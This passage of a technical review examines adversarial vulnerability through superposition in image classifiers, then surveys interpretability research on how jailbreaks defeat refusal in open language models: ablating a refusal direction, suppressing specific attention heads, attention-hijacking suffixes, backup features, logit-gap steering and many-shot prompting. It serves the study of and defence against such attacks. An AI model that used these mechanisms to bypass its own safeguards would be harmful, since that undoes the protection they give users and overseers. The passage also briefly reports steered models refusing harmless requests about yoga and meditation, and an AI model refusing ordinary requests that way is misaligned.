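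Accuracy falls in every column as the classes become more crowded, so the central claim holds up. The sizes of the drops differ because the replicators trained their models for four times as long and used stronger attacks, with settings that the original paper describes but its released code left out. Stevinson and colleagues also concluded that extra dimensions improve accuracy even when the crowding is the same. In their results, accuracy was higher with five dimensions than with two in every row but the first. That conclusion is less secure, because the replication showed a clear improvement only with four classes per dimension.

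### Why the same attack can fool several networks

The formula also explains when an attack on one network should work on another. Rotating all the directions in a network together leaves every overlap unchanged, so the best attack stays the same. Two networks can therefore have completely different activations but the same weaknesses, as long as their features overlap in the same way.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to occur together in the training data. When inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network also fooled another. When inputs came in linked pairs, 33% did. When all the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together, the networks settled on nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. The replicators found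 the same ordering across the three conditions, although their rates differed from the original ones in the two conditions with linked inputs.

Stevinson and colleagues proposed that features which often occur together end up farther apart, which limits interference. The replicators found this only when there was enough room. With less room, these features moved closer together until they merged onto a shared direction, and *Toy Models of Superposition* had described something similar. For an attacker, merged features amount to one larger contribution instead of two small ones.

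### Image classifiers

To test whether overlap also shapes attacks on real images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, image networks built like language models, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They calculated how much the attack direction, $w_t - w_s$, overlaps with each of the other classes, and compared this with how much the altered pixels changed each of those classes' scores. In one example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

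The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, with attacks that change each pixel by up to 2/255. The second column gives the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on the other eight classes.

| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
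| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

A width of 10 gives each class its own dimension, and the correlation there is weak, as the theory predicts. It fell in the same way as width increased in two other kinds of network. But some of this decline is inevitable, because in two dimensions any movement that favours "car" over "truck" has to point roughly along the line between them, so its effects on the other classes are nearly fixed. In ten dimensions, an attack can favour "car" over "truck" in many more ways.

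Accuracy under attack is more of a problem for the theory because it hardly changed with the width of the layer. Removing most of the overlap between the class directions did not make the network more robust. Stevinson and colleagues instead conclude that the vulnerability to attacks isn't just a general lack of capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose from 50% to 77% as the layer widened. Both readings are compatible with superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure. At the last layer, overlap explains which other classes an attack disturbs but not whether the attack succeeds.

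The effect also appears without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers that had no such layer, using increasing amounts of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, out of 384 available at the end of each network. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A standard training technique can therefore crowd the classes together even in a wide network.

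The arrangement of the classes also depends on how well the network has learned the task. When the researchers started from a transformer already trained on 14 million images, accuracy was close to 100% and the classes were spaced about equally, in an order that varied between training runs. The consistent arrangements in the other networks seem to reflect which classes they confuse. Shared geometry is therefore a less likely explanation for why attacks transfer between highly accurate classifiers, at least at the last layer.

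Stevinson and colleagues say they have shown that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not that it is necessary. Attackers use whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, and superposition may matter most in networks with limited capacity.

### Many overlapping features or a few sensitive directions?

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) explains similar results without overlapping features. A layer's weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. In a low-rank or nearly low-rank matrix, a few directions account for nearly all the stretching. If the squares of the stretch factors add up to 100, then 100 equal factors would each be 1, while four equal factors would each be 5. A perturbation along one of those four directions would come out five times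 as large as it would if the stretching were spread over all 100.

They tested this by training networks with a penalty that concentrates the stretching in a few directions, while holding the overall size of the weights fixed. In a small network for handwritten digits, accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the perturbations lined up with those directions. Related methods for making networks more compressible had the same effect in ResNet-18 and in vision transformers, and in ResNet-18 the effect persisted under adversarial training. Concentration also made networks more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single changes that work on many images. Making all the weights larger increased vulnerability to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones.

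The two explanations overlap, and two of the researchers, Barsbey and Birdal, worked on both papers. Squeezing many classes through a few dimensions forces a low rank and forces the directions to overlap, so the experiments with narrow layers and weight decay fit either explanation. Stevinson and colleagues argue that rank alone doesn't determine the attack. They compare two models with three classes in two dimensions. In both, class 1 points along $(1, 0)$ and class 2 along $(0, 1)$. Class 3 points along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ in the first model and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ in the second. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, the formula gives these changes to the three inputs:

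$$\text{first model: } (-1,\ 1,\ 0) \qquad \text{second model: } (-1,\ 1,\ -\sqrt{2}).$$

The attacker ignores class 3 in the first model and changes it most in the second. The attacker's leverage also differs, because it is proportional to the length of these lists, which is 1.41 in the first model and 2 in the second. Both models have the same rank and the same two stretches, so the arrangement of the features provides information that the size of the stretches doesn't.

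One could tell the explanations apart by evening out how much a layer stretches different directions, without adding dimensions. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a training penalty that does this for low-rank layers. Features would still be crowded in such a layer, so if the layer became as robust as an uncompressed one, crowding could not be the main problem. The opposite experiment would reduce the overlap between features directly. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reports that a language model can keep its performance on a fine-tuning task while using nearly perpendicular features, but leaves open whether this would make the model less vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

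The choice between the explanations matters for the additive account, but the same attack can involve both a few sensitive directions and many small contributions. When an attack moves $h$ along one direction, the readings of all 200 features that overlap with that direction change at once. This can be counted as 200 small shifts in features or one large shift along a direction. In the toy classifier, the attacker can change each piece of evidence separately. In a deep network, however, the shifts may all follow from one movement in an earlier layer, in which case the attacker does not trigger them independently.

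### Evidence from the shape of networks

Critics of the superposition explanation also cite a 2022 comparison of network shapes. If narrow layers have more superposition, a deep, narrow network should be less robust than a shallow, wide one with the same number of weights, but the comparison found the opposite. Defenders reply that this prediction assumes each layer has to represent the same amount of information. A deep network can spread its features over more layers, so its narrow layers don't necessarily hold more features per dimension.

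Other results on network shape don't clearly support either side. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, in adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, narrowing either of the first two stages reduced robustness but moderately narrowing the last stage improved it. If crowding were the main cause of vulnerability, narrowing any stage should reduce robustness. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the ResNet-18 that gained features in its deepest layers, where extra width should have been most useful. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also found that design choices significantly affect robustness. But changing a network's shape alters how it trains as well as how crowded its features are, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of superposition.

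### What a network learns from the wrong labels

Superposition could explain the experiment with altered birds labelled "cat" differently. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations encode combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. On this view, the attack raises the score for "cat" by slightly activating many features whose directions overlap with the direction for "cat". Some of these features might normally help to recognize wheels or leaves.

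Stevinson and colleagues argue that a feature's brittleness depends on how a particular network stores it. The same pattern could be robust in a network that stores it perpendicular to the directions that decide the class, and brittle in one where it overlaps with them.

Gorton and Lewis did not test their interpretation, and it is incomplete. A feature for wheels that happens to overlap with "cat" in one network would not help another network recognize real cats. For the new network to do well on ordinary photographs, the perturbations must also contain something that real cats share. Interference could add this if networks tend to store related features close together, as the vision transformers did with cats and dogs. The overlapping features would then often be ones that real cats have, and the two interpretations would be mostly compatible.

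Nakkiran's perturbations are easier to explain this way. They fooled one network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing. The perturbations could exploit overlaps that exist only in the target network, much like the attacks in the toy model with independent inputs, where only 5% transferred. A direct test would compare the overlaps in the target network with those in the copies that Nakkiran's attacks failed to fool.

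## How many parts of a language model does refusal rest on?

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) stopped chat models from refusing by removing one direction from their activations. This worked in all 13 open models they tested, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Refusal therefore seems to be a clear counterexample to the claim that contributions are many and small.

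### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the positions between the end of the request and the start of the reply. At each layer and position, they subtracted the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They tried the candidates on 64 further requests and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

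They then removed the direction at every layer and position. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. When they instead added the direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

### One direction can carry many contributions

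Let $r$ be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let $h$ be the residual stream at some layer. The strength of the refusal signal is the dot product $r \cdot h$. The stream is the sum of the token's starting vector $e$ and the outputs $C_i$ of all earlier components, so

$$r \cdot h = r \cdot e + \sum_i r \cdot C_i.$$

A signal of 4 could come from one component that adds 4 or from 200 components that add 0.02 each. Removing the direction deletes the whole signal in both cases, so the experiment can't distinguish them. Similarly, removing the one direction along which the classifier sums its 10,000 weak features would reduce its accuracy to chance.

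Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They started from perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ and considered every mixture

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

These mixtures form a cone. The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and measured how often the model complied after removing each one. They found working cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

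Five directions are still few compared with the thousands of dimensions in a residual stream. Removing just one of a cone's perpendicular directions can be enough to stop a refusal. This suggests either that each direction contributes more than the margin by which the model refuses, like each of the two circuits that test for divisibility by 6, or that later layers need all of them. If each direction carried a fifth of the evidence, removing one should usually leave enough for a refusal, so the cones don't seem to work by adding up five weak signals.

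### Tracing the direction back to attention heads

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the heads that feed the refusal direction. An attention head multiplies what it reads, $x$, by a fixed matrix $W$ before adding the result to the stream. Since

$$r \cdot (Wx) = (W^{T} r) \cdot x,$$

the vector $W^{T} r$ describes what the head has to read in order to add to refusal. Repeating the calculation layer by layer traces the direction back to the start of the model. The method ignores normalisation and the MLP layers.

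Yin and colleagues scored each head on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on jailbroken versions of the same harmful requests that it answered. They counted a head as responding differently to two kinds of prompt if its score distributions for them overlapped by less than half. In Llama 3 8B, 118 of the 416 heads they analysed responded differently to harmful and harmless requests. The jailbreaks left 80 of these about the same, weakened the refusal signal from 21 and strengthened it from 17. In Llama 2 7B, where they analysed 480 heads, the jailbreaks left 43 of the heads that responded differently about the same, weakened the signal from 20 and strengthened it from 19.

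More than 60% of the suppressed heads were in the first four layers. Heads with a stronger signal (persistent heads) were mostly in layers 5 to 12. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off, which was an overlap of less than 0.5. Llama 3 8B has seven suppressed heads with a cut-off of 0.4 and 45 with a cut-off of 0.6.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the suppressed heads matter by pushing the heads' outputs away from refusal while the models read ordinary harmful requests. The table shows how often the models then complied. The last column shows the results when they pushed 20 or 21 randomly chosen heads instead.

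| Model | Suppressed heads | Compliance, no push | 8 heads pushed | All suppressed heads pushed | Random heads pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | about 0% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21 | about 0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62 | about 6% | about 7% | about 98% | not reported |

The comparison with random heads shows that it matters which heads are pushed. However, the researchers pushed the heads in the opposite direction instead of just switching them off, and that push may be larger than anything the heads normally contribute. The experiment therefore shows how much eight heads can affect a refusal when pushed hard, but not that refusal normally depends on those eight.

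In all three models, compliance rose along an S-shaped curve as the researchers pushed more heads. Adding up the effects of the pushes would produce such a curve. If each push reduces the margin $m$ by $d$, the model switches from refusing a request to complying after $k$ pushes when $m < kd$. If most margins are close to $5d$, almost no requests switch after two pushes and nearly all switch after eight. An abrupt switch in a later layer could produce the same curve. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it recorded only whether the model complied.

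The 70B result is the best sign in this study that the number of contributions can be large. Pushing eight heads had almost no effect in that model, and it took about 40 to reach 95% compliance. Forty is roughly 2% of the heads analysed there, about the same share as eight of those analysed in the 8B model. Refusal may therefore rest on more heads as models grow, with each head mattering less. But a push of the same strength may also have less effect in a larger model, and the study used only 40 pairs of prompts to find the heads and 50 requests to test them.

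The data for the smaller models are also limited to an unusual minority of attacks. Out of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts on each model, Yin and colleagues could use only 176 pairs for Llama 3 8B and 378 for Llama 2 7B, because nearly all the other attempts failed.

### What the attacker's words do

Yin and colleagues also split each head's score among the tokens it reads, separating the tokens of the original request from those the attacker had wrapped around it. The request's tokens contributed about the same to both groups of heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero, where 1 is the standard deviation on harmless requests. The wrapper's tokens had a median contribution of about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the persistent ones.

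The totals are opposite partly because the researchers sorted the heads by whether their scores fell or rose. The attacks worked by adding text that lowered some heads' scores, and they did not need to hide the request. The same text raised other heads' scores, whereas an ideal attack on a sum would shift every contribution in the same direction.

Signals of harmfulness also persisted in the middle layers after successful attacks. The average strength of the heads' activations was about 28% lower than for refused requests in Llama 3 8B and 44% lower in Llama 2 7B. But this average ignores signs, so a head that has started to push against refusal still counts as active. Switching off the persistent heads lowered the average by a further 14% and 18%, respectively, so they are only one source of the remaining activity.

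A detector built from these activations gives better evidence that information about harm survives an attack. On one set of attacks, Gemma 2 2B's own refusals scored 0.27 as a test for harmful prompts, while the detector scored 0.98 without extra training of the model. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. For Llama 3 8B, the best version of the detector averaged 875 readings. Information about harm is therefore spread widely through the model, even though pushing a few heads can stop it from causing a refusal.

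Part of the persistent signal may be a reaction to suspicious wording. Most of the increase in the persistent heads came from the wrapper, and a prompt full of talk about having no restrictions may look harmful whatever it asks for. But in a role-playing example that Yin and colleagues examined with the detector, the words naming the forbidden content consistently raised the score in three models.

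### Heads for refusing and heads for agreeing

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used direct logit attribution on five Llama and Vicuna models to measure how much each component raised the logit of a refusing word relative to an agreeing one. In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 stood out for refusal and one in layer 26 for agreement, along with the MLP in layer 22.

These components come much later than the suppressed heads that Yin and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. Yin and colleagues did not look beyond layer 14 in this model, and direct logit attribution misses early heads that act only through later components. The early heads may supply information that the later components turn into words.

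The selection method also tends to produce a short list. He and colleagues ranked the components by score and kept those above the largest gap between neighbouring scores. If one head scored 3 and thirty others scored 1 each, this rule would select only the first head, although the other thirty together contribute ten times as much.

The researchers measured the activation of the two heads under seven kinds of jailbreak. In the table for Llama 2 7B, a value of 1 means the refusal head's usual activation on harmful requests, or the agreement head's usual activation on safe ones.

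| Prompt | Type of attack | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | none | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Harmful request | none | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| GCG | optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | several models working together | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CodeChameleon | fixed rules | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | fixed rules | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | demonstration | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | evolutionary search | 0.28 | 0.07 |
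| AutoDAN | evolutionary search | 0.76 | 0.02 |

In the figures of He et al., GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength and raised only the agreement head, while GPTFuzz did almost the reverse. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that every jailbreak suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the agreement signal. The same jailbreak can also affect models differently. CodeChameleon halved the refusal head's activation in Llama 2 7B but left it at full strength in Vicuna 7B.

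This variety fits a sum with positive and negative terms, because an attacker can overturn a refusal by weakening the terms that favor it or strengthening those that oppose it. But the terms are large, and neither head can be the whole explanation, because AutoDAN barely changed the agreement head and left the refusal head at three quarters of its strength. In one AutoDAN example, the model began by refusing, then answered as the refusal signal faded, so measurements at the start of the reply can miss the decisive change.

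### Suffixes that capture attention

Some attacks add a short string of apparently meaningless text to the end of a request. Arditi and colleagues tested one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B with 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction contributed much less with the adversarial suffix, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

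Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, examined this on a much larger scale, using 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful instructions, mainly with Gemma 2 2B. Chat models have a few fixed formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. When the researchers blocked information from passing from the suffix to those tokens, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking the suffix's other routes had much less effect. When they copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of those then succeeded.

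Attention can lower many contributions together because each head has a fixed total to distribute. Before normalising, a head gives every token a positive score. Let $R$ be the total score of the existing text and $S$ the total score of the suffix. If the existing tokens keep their scores, each of their attention weights $A_i$ becomes

$$A_i' = A_i \,\frac{R}{R+S}.$$

When a suffix has three times the score of everything else combined, it cuts every other attention weight in the head to a quarter of its previous value. Each contribution the head takes from the request shrinks by that same factor, so the many small shifts within a head have a single cause.

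Ben-Tov and colleagues found that in the later layers, successful suffixes supplied nearly all of what attention added at the last formatting token, while the request's share almost disappeared. Suffixes that worked on many requests tended to dominate more strongly, with a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. The same tendency held among prompts that the model refused, so the dominance was not just a by-product of success.

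As a defence, they took the strongest 1% of the contributions flowing from the user's message to the formatting tokens and cut each to a tenth of its size. The attack success rate fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2 2B, 16% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two percentage points or less.

One percent of the contributions can be a large number, because there is a separate one for each combination of head, message token and formatting token. With 200 heads, 40 message tokens and five formatting tokens, there would be 40,000 contributions, and the defence would weaken 400 of them. So the result shows that the contributions are very unequal, but hundreds of them could still matter.

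The attention effect was much weaker in handwritten jailbreaks, so it can't be a general explanation. The evidence conflicts even for suffixes. The suffix in Qwen 1.8B weakened the main refusal heads, but the GCG attacks on Llama 2 7B did not affect the main refusal head. The two studies used different models and defined the important heads differently, which may explain the disagreement.

### Features that become active when others stop

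Switching off parts of a model can also activate other parts, as the work on self-repair found for factual recall. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found signs of this in refusal. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B into features. For each of 861 harmful requests, they searched for a small set of features that the model needed in order to refuse.

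The search succeeded for about 70% of the requests in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Across all requests, it found 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, so any one refusal may depend on far fewer. The search also covered up to 200 candidates per layer in Gemma but only ten in Llama, where larger sets made the model produce nonsense. As a control, the researchers switched off equal numbers of random active features, which produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma.

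Many of the supposedly necessary features were inactive on the requests for which the model needed them. When Prakash and colleagues switched off only the active ones, the number of jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They interpret the inactive features as backups that become active when the usual ones disappear. In Llama, 74% of these features did become active after the researchers switched off the others.

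The Llama result calls for caution because about 97% of the newly active features responded to the marker that opens every text, before the model has read any of the request. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) had excluded that marker from its analysis of the same two models because the marker's activations were abnormally large and uninformative. The evidence from Gemma is better. When Prakash and colleagues raised the backup features in Gemma during harmless requests, the model called meditation illegal and refused to discuss it. The same test on Llama produced no clear refusals.

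They also tested whether the features interact. A factorisation machine starts from a weighted sum of the features' activations $x_i$, as a linear model does, and adds a term for every pair of features:

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} (u_i \cdot u_j)\, x_i x_j.$$

If contributions simply add, the factorisation machine does not need its last sum, which covers interactions between pairs of features. In Llama, switching off features that the researchers chose with the factorisation machine produced jailbreaks for 330 of 372 requests. Switching off the features with the largest weights in a linear model produced jailbreaks for only 101 of the full set of 861 requests.

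Prakash and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal features interact nonlinearly. However, the comparison favoured the factorisation machine, because the researchers used it to find features similar to those they already knew to be important, but ranked the linear model's features by weight alone. Llama provides more direct evidence. Switching off the newly found features there deactivated 12% of the original ones on average and weakened the rest by 81%, so their contributions can't be independent. In Gemma, switching off the new features deactivated only 3% of the original ones and did not weaken the others.

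### Many inputs and a narrow passage

Yeo and colleagues tested most directly how the parts work together. For each of seven categories of harm, they picked the 20 features with the most influence on refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's list. Suppressing these shared features made the models comply much more often than suppressing category-specific features did, even on requests from the category in question. In Llama, suppressing only the category-specific features had little effect.

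The specific features still mattered, because they drove the shared ones. Suppressing the specific features cut the activation of the shared features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while suppressing a random set 100 times as large cut it by only 5% and 19%. Different signs of harm, such as violence or drugs, therefore activate a small shared set of features that leads to refusal. The size of that set partly depends on the method, since a list of 20 features can share at most 20 with the others.

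Yeo and colleagues then studied harmful requests reworded to look innocent. They compared each with an openly harmful version that the model refused, and measured how much the features' activation fell.

| Model and features | Successful jailbreaks | Failed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, specific to a harm | 49% | 30% |
| Gemma, shared refusal features | 73% | 18% |
| Llama, specific to a harm | 10% | 5% |
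| Llama, shared refusal features | 40% | 10% |

In Llama, successful jailbreaks left most of the evidence of harm in place but weakened its effect on refusal, so the attacker did not have to reduce each piece of evidence separately. In Gemma, the evidence itself also fell by half. This is closer to the additive account, but the evidence also fell by 30% in jailbreaks that failed.

Another example from Gemma suggests that the effects don't simply add. One word in an adversarial suffix sharply lowered the shared refusal features, and after that, suppressing the harm features made much less difference. This may simply be because a feature that is already almost inactive can't fall much further.

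Refusal in these models is better described as many inputs feeding a much smaller set of later parts than as either many weak contributions or a few strong ones. More than a hundred heads in Llama 3 8B respond to harm, but the model can fail to refuse when an attack weakens the smaller set. This only partly supports the additive account, because an attacker can bypass the many inputs together, and the later parts are neither very small nor triggered independently.

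We don't know how many parts refusal rests on in the strongest current models, because all these experiments used open models from 2023 and 2024. In the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, He and colleagues found that jailbreaks made harmful requests look safe inside the model in similar ways at both sizes, but they did not test how many heads an attack has to weaken. The experiment that pushed heads in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 suggests that refusal rests on more parts as models grow.

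## Do the pushes in a jailbreak add up to the margin they must overcome?

Most of the refusal experiments recorded only whether a model complied, but to test whether an attack's separate effects add up, researchers have to measure the margin on each prompt before and after the attack. The experiments' results suggest that some kind of total decides many outcomes, but that the effect of one push often depends on the others.

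### The gap at the first word

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measure how far a model leans towards refusal at the first word of its reply. They listed tokens that typically open a refusal, $R$, and tokens that typically open an agreeable answer, $A$. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the refusal–affirmation logit gap is

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in A} z_t.$$

They compared three models before and after alignment training, on 520 harmful prompts.

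| Model | Median gap before training | Median gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 14.8 |

Training widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model. A gap of 1.5 means the most likely refusing token is about 4.5 times as probable as the most likely agreeing one, and a gap of 12.7 means it is about 330,000 times as probable. However, Li and Liu warn against comparing gaps across model families, because the numbers depend on how each model splits words into tokens.

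A short piece of text added to a request can close the gap. Li and Liu write the condition for this as a sum, in which the reductions caused by the added tokens must come to at least the original gap. This resembles the additive account, but it holds by definition. Each token's reduction is the gap just before it minus the gap just after it, so the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (\Delta_{i-1} - \Delta_i) = \Delta_0 - \Delta_k.$$

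The sum would be correct even if the effect of each token depended entirely on the tokens before it.

A better test of additivity is whether a token's effect on its own predicts its effect in combination with others. Li and Liu scored tokens individually on the original prompt, then compared those scores with the reductions in the gap when the same tokens were added in sequence. The correlation was 0.60 in Gemma, 0.42 in Llama and 0.11 in Qwen, so the individual scores explain about a third of the variation at best. The test is imperfect because the scores also included terms other than the gap, but Li and Liu also note that a phrase can close the gap by more than its tokens' scores would predict, so the pushes don't simply add at the level of words.

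Kinds of added text that left a smaller gap tended to succeed more often. Li and Liu call this an internal consistency check because they had selected their text for closing the gap, but the pattern also held for two kinds of text they had not selected this way.

They also compared adding the text with removing the refusal direction. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, removing the direction raised the attack success rate from 0% to 60%, and adding the text raised it to 52%. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version, removing the direction raised the rate only from 2% to 11%, while adding the text raised it to 25%. So the text probably also works in ways that the refusal direction doesn't capture in the smaller model.

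### How far a suffix pushes

A suffix that an attacker optimises for one request often works on others. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested what predicts this transfer in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They produced 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model.

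Let $r$ be the refusal direction, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the model's activations at the end of the request without and with the suffix. The researchers calculated three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity, $a \cdot r$, is how strongly the request activates refusal before the attack.
- Suffix push, $(a - a') \cdot r$, is how much the suffix reduces that signal.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations in all other directions.

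They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of success from a weighted sum. It included the product of each pair of quantities, to allow for interactions, and adjusted for individual requests and suffixes. The table shows how much the log-odds change when a quantity rises by one standard deviation.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
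| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

In Qwen, a push one standard deviation stronger than average multiplies the odds of success by about 21. If only the remaining refusal signal mattered, a unit of connectivity and a unit of push would have equal and opposite effects. The effects in the table have opposite signs, as expected, but their sizes can't be compared because the researchers rescaled each quantity by its own spread. The interactions were small relative to the main effects, which is also consistent with the contributions adding together.

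However, the three quantities and their interactions explained only part of the variation: 69% in Qwen and just 19% in Llama 3.2. Orthogonal shift predicted success in all four models when the researchers tested it alone, but became much less important once they included the push. Suffixes that push hard against refusal probably tend to move the activations in other directions too.

Rewording requests gave weaker evidence. In Qwen and Llama 3.2, versions of a request with a stronger refusal signal tended to be harder to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18. The push, like the refusal signal, may come from few components or many.

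### After the first word

Qi and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. An attack that changes the opening may therefore have little left to overcome. This makes the first-word gap more useful than it might seem, but the gap misses replies that begin like a refusal and then give the harmful answer. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja found that the reply to a successful jailbreak began with the same word as the model's refusal of the original request in 10.0% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.5% for Gemma 2 2B.

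Other training methods can have a more lasting effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method and 9.0 with a staged method. The staged method also gave better protection against attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the reply.

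Even without such training, a model can still register harm well into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal is hard to read from the words of the answer but becomes clear when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. It also becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, followed the margin through the whole reply. At each step, they subtracted the average logit of refusing words from that of agreeing words. They tested four models with three kinds of attack, using 60 harmful requests for each combination.

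To compare models, they put the margins of successful attacks on a relative scale. On this scale, 0 is the average for all harmful requests under the same attack, and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same wrapper. Three combinations had similar success rates but different margins:

| Attack and model | Success rate | Margin before the reply | Margin during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
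| DeepInception on Llama | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| GCG on Mistral | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| DeepInception on Qwen | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 |

During successful replies, Llama's margin was close to its level for harmless requests, while Mistral's was slightly below its average for harmful ones. Qwen's values were not reliably different from zero. The scale is only suitable for comparing attacks with similar success rates, because the harmful average includes successful attacks, so the values move towards zero as success becomes more common.

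The margin over the first five tokens partly predicted whether an attack succeeded. In random pairs of one successful and one failed attack, this margin was more favourable to agreement in the successful attack 77% of the time. In 40.0% of failed attacks and 7.7% of successful ones, the margin favoured agreement before the reply began but favoured refusal on average during it. So later contributions can still produce a refusal when the balance before the reply favours the attacker.

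A rule that stopped replies based on when the margin first favoured refusal cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but it had no effect on multi-turn attacks in any of the four models.

### Does a larger dose have a larger effect?

If small pushes add up, an attacker who supplies more of them should do better. Many-shot jailbreaking allows a direct test, because the attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering harmful questions and can vary their number. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a finding by Anil and colleagues (2024) and replicates it in Llama 3.1 8B. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the negative log probability of the harmful reply falls as a power law:

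$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply}) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

A lower value means a more probable reply, so more examples help the attacker. But the curve differs from what equal, independent pushes would produce. Suppose a model must choose between refusing and answering, and each extra example adds 0.25 to the log-odds of answering. The table compares the resulting values with a power law that starts from the same value and has $\alpha = 0.5$.

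| Examples | Equal pushes | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.00001 | 0.5 |

Under the power law, the first few examples have a large effect and later ones add less and less. If every example gave an equal push, the value would fall steadily and then drop almost to zero.

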